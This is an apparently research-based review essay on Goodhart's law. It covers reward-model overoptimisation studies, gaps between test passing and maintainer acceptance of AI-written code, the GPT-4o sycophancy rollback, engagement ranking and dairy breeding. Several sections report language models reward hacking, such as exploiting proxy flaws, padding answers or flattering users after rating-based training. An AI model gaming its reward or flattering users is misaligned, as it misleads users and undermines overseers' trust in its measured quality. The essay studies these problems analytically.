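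The first theorem proves that such policies exist, but training might not find one. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty will more likely let both score and KL grow, possibly with real improvement. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL at a fixed target. The model can then raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme, and they expect it to give up quality to do so. They support this expectation with a toy model but don't prove it.

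One remedy is to bound the score, since a bounded score can't be heavy-tailed. But this does harm where true value is also heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with bounded rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Measuring the decline with a model as judge

Much of this work tries to explain an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who studied how true quality changes as a language model is pushed harder towards a high score. Measuring true quality with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they instead used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

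They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the initial model as d = √KL, and found that these curves fit the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

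Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. In both cases, gold reward rises and then falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-n, they chose the curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They note that the second curve can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The curves show both where gold reward starts to fall and where it drops below its initial level. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its initial level at d = α/β, twice as far. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its initial level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Because KL for best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, doubling d takes far more than twice as many answers. If gold reward peaked at about 19 answers per question, the gain would disappear at about 8,100, assuming the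 curve holds that far.

Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

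Independent normal error can't produce these results, because with such error gold reward would always rise with the proxy's score. Either heavy-tailed error or error that depends on the value could produce them. Kwa and colleagues favour the second explanation because the reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's might have had heavier tails. Answers that exploit a flaw in the proxy may also be bad in themselves, as when padding an answer raises its score and makes it worse.

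The experiment's main limitation is that no person judged the answers in the optimisation runs. The gold model has its own flaws, and the proxies may share some of them because they are the same kind of program. If both models gave high scores to something people disliked, the experiment would record it as an improvement. The labels also lacked the inconsistency of human ratings. The experiment is good evidence that optimising a learned copy of a standard can eventually worsen results as measured by the standard itself, but not of how soon people would notice a decline.

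*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a model, in this case GPT-4, again judged the outputs.

### When true reward rises, falls or does both

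An imperfect score doesn't always lead to a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest exception, a score that overrates every answer by the same amount. As with the equally inflated credit scores, the ranking doesn't change, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true reward may change as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the second pattern reward hacking and the third "reward grokking". In their abstract, they describe the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n, but their theorem only limits true reward to at most one turning point, which allows all four patterns.

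Even that claim is too strong, because they state it for every true reward that is bounded and never negative. In the glitch example, expected value rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. Limiting V to between −6 and 6 and adding 6 would satisfy the theorem's conditions without changing the pattern. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found the same pattern in numerical calculations with log-normal error, though they could not prove it and warn that the numbers may be unreliable.

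Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to find the best amount of selection. If there are two turning points, a search that assumes only one could settle on the bottom of the dip.

One experiment used a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where the relationship was reversed. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a softer form of selection beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% with about 50 or more samples. In another experiment, small reward models were trained on labels from a larger one, and a quarter of the labels were made wrong to imitate human disagreement. In some runs, the true reward peaked and then declined. When a proxy consistently disagreed with the true reward, it was best not to select at all. A model again supplied the true reward.

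### Forecasting the gain from human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human judgements and ask a more modest question. If several people have rated the same items, can we predict how much human-rated quality will improve when a proxy is optimised gently? They approximate the gain as

A√KL + B × KL.

The first coefficient, A, measures how fast quality improves initially. It equals √2 times the covariance of human rating and proxy score, divided by the score's standard deviation. The second, B, measures how the curve bends. It depends on whether people give good ratings to items with scores far from average in either direction, with a correction for skew in the scores. When A is positive, a negative B means the gains are starting to level off.

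In the normal case with equal variances, A is 1 and B is 0, so the gain is √KL and never levels off. The formula has the same shape as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to experiments over a long range, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. Choi and colleagues derive the formula mathematically for very small changes.

They estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and tested the forecast on the rest. Most tests used one person's rating as the proxy and the other raters' ratings as the human standard. In one test, GPT-4o supplied the proxy. The table gives results at a KL of 0.10, the largest in the main tests. Each row has its own rating scale.

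| Items rated | Average gain | Average error of the forecast | Error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The forecast was off by 4% to 17% of the gain. More flexible statistical methods did about as well, so the formula is appealing mostly because it is simple and its two numbers are easy to interpret.

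A KL of 0.10 represents very weak optimisation. Picking the better of just two answers already has a KL of about 0.19, and only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n cases that Choi and colleagues checked were within their range. They add that a negative B doesn't predict an eventual decline. Their main tests only gave more weight to existing items with high scores, without training a model. In a small training experiment that used a reward model in place of people, the real gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved.

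Choi and colleagues have human ratings up to a KL of 0.10, and Gao and colleagues have a model's ratings up to a KL of about 10 for best-of-n. Any decline that people would see is therefore somewhere in the range covered only by the model's ratings.

### Is the harmful case the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* claims that for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, the strong version of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default". It argues that avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the value. Human preferences are complex, and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that a score leaves unconstrained. Nobody can check the tails in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal.

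When many small, independent errors add up, their total tends towards a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, so having many dimensions isn't enough to produce heavy tails. There must also be something such as a few dimensions in which the error can be enormous, or errors that reinforce one another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback could produce heavy tails. In their simulation, a program recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen, and the score underestimates that effect. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the score and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest score achieved 986 on the true goal, while the best version achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang invented the user, and say the example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

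Our ignorance of the tails is a reason for caution, but it is equally a reason to doubt any claim about which case is the default, including the claim that it is the harmful one.

Kwa and colleagues provide some direct evidence from two open reward models. They used 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. The best one they found was so unlikely under the base model that producing it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of more than 13 from the base model and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

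This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models. But a sample of 16,000 answers has about an 85% chance of not including a flaw that appears once in 100,000, and a stronger search might find inputs that this one missed. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

The tails of a score are also difficult to use as evidence because best-of-n depends only on how the score ranks the answers. Replacing a heavy-tailed positive score with its logarithm would make the tail much thinner, but best-of-n would still choose the same answer. Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of the value, and the decline that Gao and colleagues measured suggests that it often isn't. *Take Goodhart Seriously* could therefore be right that harm is common, even if heavy tails are rare.

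Measuring how people rate answers at each level of the score, especially the highest, would be more informative. Researchers could sample answers from the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of a reward model's scores and ask several people to rate each one without seeing its score. If average ratings kept rising, stronger selection would still be helping over that range. If they fell, the reward model would be misleading at the top, whatever its tails looked like. The answers would need to come from the system under test, optimised as much as its developers intend, because training can make a flaw common even if it was too rare to appear in any sample from the base model.

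## Cases where a score and a human judgement were both recorded

Finding out whether maximising a score has sacrificed something people value requires records of both the score and people's judgement of the results. Most organisations record only the score. Records of both exist for AI-written code, a chat assistant, a social media feed and dairy cattle.

| Case | Measured outcome | Judged quality | Comparison |
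|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Automated tests passed | Whether a project's maintainers would accept the code | The same code, judged both ways |
| A software company using AI | Changes merged per engineer | Human review, later reversals | Before and after a target |
| Chat assistant | Users' ratings | Expert testers' impressions | New version and old version |
| Social media feed | Engagement | Whether users say they want such posts | Ranked feed and chronological feed |
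| Dairy cattle | Milk yield | Fertility | Selected and unselected cows |

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers on a shared project propose each change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems that people fixed this way. It scores an AI system by running automated tests on the system's fixes. Maintainers also care about things these tests don't check, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's style.

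METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human judgement on a small scale. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems.

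The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so code that fell short of the maintainers' standard might still have saved them time. The estimate is very rough and comes from people who had not worked on the projects.

In a follow-up, METR (2026), four real maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents without being told which requests came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose fixes did as well as the human ones would score 100%. After this correction, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate (35 points without it), and maintainers would have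 rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

The correction adjusts for error in the human judgement, and it assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI fix as a good human one. The test scores contain error too. Maintainers rejected some fixes for their style, which the tests were never meant to measure, but they rejected others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so other valid solutions can fail them. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, though it did not pick them at random.

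The gap therefore comes partly from omission and partly from measurement error. Gaming probably does not explain the 2025 result, because the agent never saw the tests and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

There is little sign of a trade-off either. In the 2025 study, poor documentation and formatting were about as common in code that failed the tests as in code that passed, although 15 pull requests are too few to rule out a difference. In the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed slightly more tests than the older Claude Opus 4 and also wrote better code by the maintainers' standards, so AI coding systems could evidently still improve on both measures at once.

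Divergence requires a choice between options, so a gap between two pass rates alone does not count. The closest the data comes to this is a choice between models. For each model, METR estimated the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Task length by automated tests | Task length by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
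| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first of the five models both on the tests and with the maintainers. Without it, GPT-5 would rank first on the tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rank first with the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the order in the last column may be partly due to chance. But METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

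A fix either passes the tests or fails, so several fixes for the same problem will often tie for the highest score, and the tests can't show which of them a maintainer would accept.

Neither study covers AI-written code after revision. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to reviewers' comments, as human developers usually do. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison dates from September 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

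### A target of twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

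Over this period, the share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. On these figures, the company doubled its measured outcome with almost no loss of quality.

Developers could have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The timing also counts against gaming, since output barely changed when the company announced the target but rose when each developer began using AI, and kept rising with further use. The study is therefore better evidence of how AI tools affect output than of how people respond to pressure to raise a number.

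The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because the company changed how it decided what to merge. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Total volume roughly tripled, so by these figures the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, while the number on which a reviewer wrote a comment grew by only about two-thirds.

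Reversals are more informative, because they happen after the merge. If weaker review had let through many more bad changes, developers should have had to undo a larger share of merged changes. But a count of reversals misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works but is hard to maintain. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

Whether the judged quality declined depends on what people value. The study found no decline in whether the software worked, but if people also want someone at the company to have read and understood the code, quality fell for a growing share of it. The count of merged pull requests could not show this.

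Several differences could explain why METR's maintainers rejected so much AI code while this company merged it. The company's developers could revise their pull requests, and they had newer models for part of the period. Their output also rose mainly in repositories created since 2022, with only a small and statistically uncertain gain in older ones. METR's maintainers work on long-established projects, where standards tend to be strict.

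The study can't show what would have happened without the AI tools, because developers chose when to start using them. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started, using developers whose AI use had not changed to estimate the general trend. Their main estimate is that AI raised output per developer to about 1.5 times its earlier level, less than the doubling in the raw figures, and they are more confident of the direction than the size. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

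### A chat assistant that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version was sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

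OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

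Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, also seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation that measured it. OpenAI released the new version based on the evaluations and the A/B test, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

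OpenAI could release the new version or keep the old one. The new version did better on the measured outcome, but OpenAI later judged the old one better. If we accept that later judgement, this is a case of divergence, and also of deterioration, because the old version was both the better option and the starting point. The shortfall therefore equals the loss from the starting point. We can't calculate that amount from OpenAI's account, which gives no figures for the ratings or for how much worse the answers became.

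The judgement is also OpenAI's own, and a company has reasons other than product quality to reverse an unpopular release. Some users may still have preferred the new version. A blind comparison, in which people rated answers from both versions without knowing which was which, would be stronger evidence than the withdrawal.

Two explanations fit the account. The ratings may have shared an error, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers over better ones. Training on such ratings would encourage flattery even if nobody was trying to cheat. Or the ratings may have been accurate but incomplete. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written a few days earlier, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may sincerely like a flattering answer today and be worse off after a month of them. Testing the explanations would require training the model with and without the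 ratings signal, then measuring both the accuracy of its answers and how users fared over time.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well this serves users by asking them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then saw the posts in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

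Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the ranked feed increases the time people spend on the platform, which is the measured outcome. The table compares the ranked feed with the chronological feed on what users reported, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |
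| Post makes the reader feel happy | +0.12 |
| Post makes the reader feel angry | +0.27 |
| Post makes the reader feel anxious | +0.12 |
| Post makes the reader feel sad | +0.09 |
| Author expresses hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

Across all posts, users liked the ranked feed slightly more than the chronological one, and it made them both happier and angrier. They preferred the chronological feed only for political posts. Both differences are small. If the ratings were normally distributed, users would rate a random post from the ranked feed above a random chronological post about 52% of the time, or 45% of the time among political posts. These percentages are rough, because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent.

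If H is what users say they want to see, the ranked feed caused deterioration for political posts but not overall. The other posts in the ranked feed must have made up for the political ones, either because users liked them more or because the mix of topics was different.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's posts, about 20 per user, by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten in this ranking have the highest stated preference of any ten, so any ten that users liked less fall short on H. The top ten were also less angry and less partisan than the posts in the engagement ranking. The comparison shows a shortfall in H, but not necessarily in combined utility, because nobody asked users how much engagement they would give up for posts they say they want.

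Ranking by stated preference can also leave out things people value. The re-ranked feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Posts hostile to the other side were about as common as before. Someone who wants people to encounter opposing views could prefer the engagement ranking for that reason. The result might change with a larger pool of posts, since Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of the 20 posts for engagement.

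*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of engagement cause the problem. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. Users' own values had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the values in those posts, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that X's ranking made more prominent. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

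Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to posts they disagree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies had that weight and all other engagement counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. Changing the weights might therefore bring many of the benefits that people hope to get by no longer ranking posts by engagement.

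Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation by changing the weights. Their labelled records of users' own engagement come from only 149 people. A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of a bad feed than a user saying they don't want to see a post, because someone who cares about kindness may still want to read about cruelty.

The evidence for a trade-off is strongest for political posts, where engagement and stated preference conflict. Gaming may contribute if people write angrier posts to rank higher. Milli and colleagues note that such posts would also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds would understate the ranking's full effect. They could not measure this because they studied each feed at a single point in time. Their participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in an earlier national survey.

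### Milk yield and fertility in dairy cows

Dairy breeding has the longest record of the four cases, and that record continues past the point when breeders widened their objective. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average annual milk yield of an American Holstein cow rose from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg between 1964 and 2004. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Both changes were almost linear.

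Breeders found fertility hard to score, even though it is not a matter of taste. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits* explains that they lacked precise measures that did not depend on how a farm managed its cows, and that some farms recorded only the last insemination, omitting the unsuccessful ones. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that breeders also thought they could safely leave fertility out because they expected better management to compensate for any genetic decline, which turned out to be wrong.

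The strongest evidence that selection caused the decline comes from the University of Minnesota, which has kept two groups of Holsteins with the same feed, housing and climate since 1964. It selected one group for high milk yield and left the other unselected. Milk yield and fertility didn't change in the unselected group, while both followed the national trend in the selected group. Because the two groups lived under the same conditions, those conditions can't be the main reason for the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the selected group matched the whole country's cows so closely.

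Ma and colleagues also compared the animals' DNA. They found 234 regions that selection had changed, 125 of which contained or lay close to genes known to affect fertility. In these 125 regions, the variants that increased milk were especially likely to reduce fertility, which is evidence of a biological trade-off between the two. The missing records, a form of measurement error, explain why breeders could overlook the decline but not why it happened.

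The trade-off was weak in any one generation. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a genetic correlation of −0.18 between protein production and daughter pregnancy rate (the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period). If we use protein as a stand-in for milk, the sampling model predicts that raising genetic merit for M by one standard deviation lowers H by 0.18 of a standard deviation. Five such gains would lower H by 0.9 of a standard deviation. Genes account for only about 4% of the variation in daughter pregnancy rate, so a farmer looking at individual cows would have had little chance of noticing the genetic decline early.

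Fertility clearly deteriorated, but combined utility may not have. In the sampling model, selecting on M with this correlation lowers expected U only if λ is above about 5.6, with both quantities in standard deviations. The raw figures give a similar picture. Annual milk yield per cow rose by 5,015 kg, and cows needed about 30 more days to conceive. If a cow has roughly one pregnancy a year, each extra day would have to be as bad for the farmer as losing more than 167 kg of milk to outweigh the gain, which is over five days' milk from an average cow in 2004.

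If only milk and fertility count, selection for milk therefore probably left things better than in 1964, but not as good as breeders could have made them. This calculation leaves out the cost of feed and the rise in veterinary expenses that Ma and colleagues mention, and it gives no separate weight to the cows' health. People who care about these things could reasonably conclude that the change made matters worse.

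Breeders eventually added fertility to the indexes they use to choose bulls and cows. Denmark, Finland and Sweden did so in 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the genetic trend for fertility among their Holstein bulls has been upward since. The United States began evaluating bulls and cows for daughter pregnancy rate in 2003. According to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, the American rate has risen since 2000, and the shift towards selecting for reproduction and health was a key reason.

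An evaluation that began in 2003 can't have started a recovery in 2000. Breeders had been adding other traits to the American evaluation since 1994, and some of these may have helped fertility indirectly. Management also improved. The rate farmers observed rose more than its genetic part, and *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes some of the improvement to programmes that time insemination more precisely.

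The first official evaluations based on DNA also appeared in January 2009, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*. Breeders could now estimate a young animal's genetic merit without waiting for its daughters to grow up. This especially helps with traits like fertility, where a cow's own record is weak evidence about her genes. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* lists daughter pregnancy rate among the traits that responded most strongly in the United States. The later part of the recovery therefore reflects both better information about H and breeders' reason to use it.

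Separate evidence suggests that selection could achieve a recovery of this size. One study in *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* compared cows in herds that used the same breeding programme for every animal. Among cows that had calved once, those in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter, and among older cows the difference was 36 days. Differences within today's herds are about as large as the whole decline between 1964 and 2004.

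The evidence for the decline in fertility is much stronger than the evidence for what reversed it. The decline was measured against an unselected group, but the evidence on the recovery comes from trends over years when the index, the technology and herd management all changed. A comparable test of the recovery would have continued selecting one group for milk alone after 2003 and selected another for both milk and fertility.

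### Why these cases give no base rate

These cases are well known partly because what happened in them was striking. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the past year, but it described at length only the one it withdrew. Suppose 2% of a company's updates go badly, and it writes a detailed account of every bad update but only 1% of the good ones. About two-thirds of its accounts will then describe failures.

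Selection bias can also favour successful cases. The company that He and colleagues studied agreed to share its records, but a company whose software had become unreliable might have refused.

Requiring both a score and a human judgement excludes more cases. Asking maintainers to review hundreds of pull requests is expensive, and people are more likely to pay for it when they already suspect the score. METR did its first comparison after a trial in which, to its surprise, experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI. When a score and people's judgement agree, often nobody records the judgement.

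Rates within a single study avoid some of this. Milli and colleagues chose their main hypotheses and outcomes before collecting data, and reported the results that favoured the ranked feed as well as those that did not. METR's figure of roughly half applies to all the passing fixes in its sample, not just the worst ones. But these rates come from one platform in February 2023 and three software projects, so they can't be applied to proxies in general.

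A base rate would require choosing the decisions before anyone knew how they had turned out. A company could take every A/B test it ran in a year and ask people to compare the two versions without knowing which had won. The share of tests in which they preferred the losing version would be a base rate for divergence between the score and human judgement, at least for that company's decisions.

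## Ways to choose without maximising one score

A news site that wants both clicks and accuracy could add the editor's marks to the score, but then somebody has to choose how much weight to give those marks. Other methods don't need an explicit weight. Some rely on people's judgement of H, and others restrict how hard an optimiser may search for a high M.

### A minimum level of judged quality

The simplest method is to set a minimum for H and maximise M among the options that reach it. If the editor requires at least 60 marks, headline A is ruled out because it has only 20. B, C, D and E all qualify, and the site runs B because it has the most clicks of the four. At λ = 0.5, B is 3 below the best headline, C, whereas A is 20 below it.

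Setting a minimum has much the same effect as choosing a weight. A minimum of 60 selects the same headline as any weight between 0.075 and 0.35. Rolf and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for a lender that maximises profit but must limit the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. The lender makes the same decisions as if it weighed profit against a welfare score that is positive for the disadvantaged group and negative for the other. The smaller the permitted difference, the larger the implied weight on welfare.

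People may find it easier to name a minimum than an exchange rate, but a minimum doesn't show how much of the other measure they give up to meet it. If the editor sets a minimum of 85 marks, the site has to run D, which gets 10 more marks than C but 20 fewer clicks. At λ = 0.5, the shortfall is 15. On the quarter circle, someone with λ = 0.2 who sets a minimum of 0.1 for H recovers about three-quarters of the shortfall from ignoring H. A minimum of 0.6 gives them a utility of 0.92, which is worse than the 1.00 they get from ignoring H.

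Setting a minimum for H and then maximising M works whatever the shape of the frontier, and it can reach compromises that a weighted sum would miss. But where M and H conflict, the optimiser will lower H to the minimum, so the minimum should be a level people would be content to get every time.

This method needs very little judgement because the editor can read the headlines in order of clicks and stop at the first one that passes, which means reading only A and B. The table shows the same procedure for 1,000 headlines when M and H are independent and normally distributed and λ = 1.

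| Rule | Headlines read, on average | Expected M | Expected H | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicks | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Most clicks, with H in the top half | 2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Most clicks, with H in the top tenth | 10 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Highest U | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Reading about ten headlines gives the editor about three-quarters of the improvement that reading all 1,000 would. If M and H are negatively correlated, fewer of the most-clicked headlines will pass, and the editor will have to read more.

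Errors in the marks weaken the guarantee. Suppose the true H and the error in the mark are independent of each other and of M, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the site requires a mark of at least 2, the headlines that pass average a true H of only about 1.3. A minimum for accuracy also doesn't protect a third quality that nobody marks.

### Choosing from a displayed frontier

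People can also look at the available options before they commit to anything. An editor who sees the clicks and marks for headlines A to D can pick C without stating how much weight each measure gets.

Rolf and colleagues draw such a frontier for the policymaker in their model, who accepts or rejects cases. They give welfare a weight of α and profit a weight of 1 − α, then plot total profit against total welfare as α goes from 0 to 1.

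For the YouTube videos, they based profit on view counts, and quality on a program's estimate of how likely each video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement would raise average quality by 1.1%. At α = 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% would mean giving up 5.2% of engagement. For the same gain in quality, the second trade gives up almost 200 times as much engagement as the first, so a manager with only a vague idea of λ could accept the first and refuse the second.

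The curve's accuracy depends on the predictions used to draw it. Rolf and colleagues compared their curve with one based on 541 hand-labelled videos, and the shapes were similar. They call this check optimistic because the program had learned from the same labels. In another experiment, they chose which abalone (a shellfish) to harvest. Profit depended on meat and shell, and welfare depended on age, because harvesting older animals is more sustainable. Predictions based on data from 33 animals still gave a useful curve. With 16 animals, the welfare predictions were so poor that giving them any weight reduced welfare.

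These experiments are evidence that a frontier can reveal ways to improve one objective with little loss on another. They don't show that people choose well when they see a frontier, because none of them asked a policymaker to pick a point on it.

A frontier also becomes harder to choose from as the number of qualities grows. Among 1,000 options with independent qualities, the frontier contains 7 or 8 options when there are two qualities, about 29 when there are three, and about 157 when there are five. Few people could compare 157 options on five qualities, so somebody would have to shorten the list first, perhaps by setting minimums.

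### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies for the robot in their model, which would otherwise reduce every attribute omitted from its proxy to the minimum. For these results, they assume Compactness, concave utility and convex cost. The last two assumptions rule out increasing returns.

Their first remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the attributes its proxy omits. If the proxy measures the value of the other attributes correctly, utility rises by the same amount as the proxy. In the recommender example, with diversity and well-being held at their starting level of 6, the robot can raise revenue and engagement quality from 2 to about 3.74 each. Combined utility rises from 16 to about 19.5, close to the maximum of 20, whereas the unrestricted robot would end at 14.1.

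The result depends on the starting point. If a site's headlines were already misleading, they would stay that way, because the robot can't improve accuracy either. It also can't make trades that people would welcome, such as giving up a little diversity for a lot of revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the restriction would be hard to implement because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Impact minimisation is meant to avoid this problem by limiting how much an AI system changes the world as a whole, but they expect this to be hard to do reliably too.

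### Updating the proxy

The second remedy lets people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if we assume the worst case, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute missing from the proxy only as far as needed to raise the proxy. People give the robot a proxy containing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a unit of resources currently adds the most utility. Near the current state, any efficient increase in this proxy also increases combined utility. People then recalculate the sensitivities and issue a new proxy before the robot has moved too far.

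This guarantees improvement but can stop short of the best state. Suppose the proxy can include two of four attributes. Three attributes are at 4 and the fourth is at about 7.21, which together use all the resources. Utility is 19.2 and could still rise to 20, but the guarantee no longer applies because the three lower attributes are equally sensitive, so no pair of them can be singled out.

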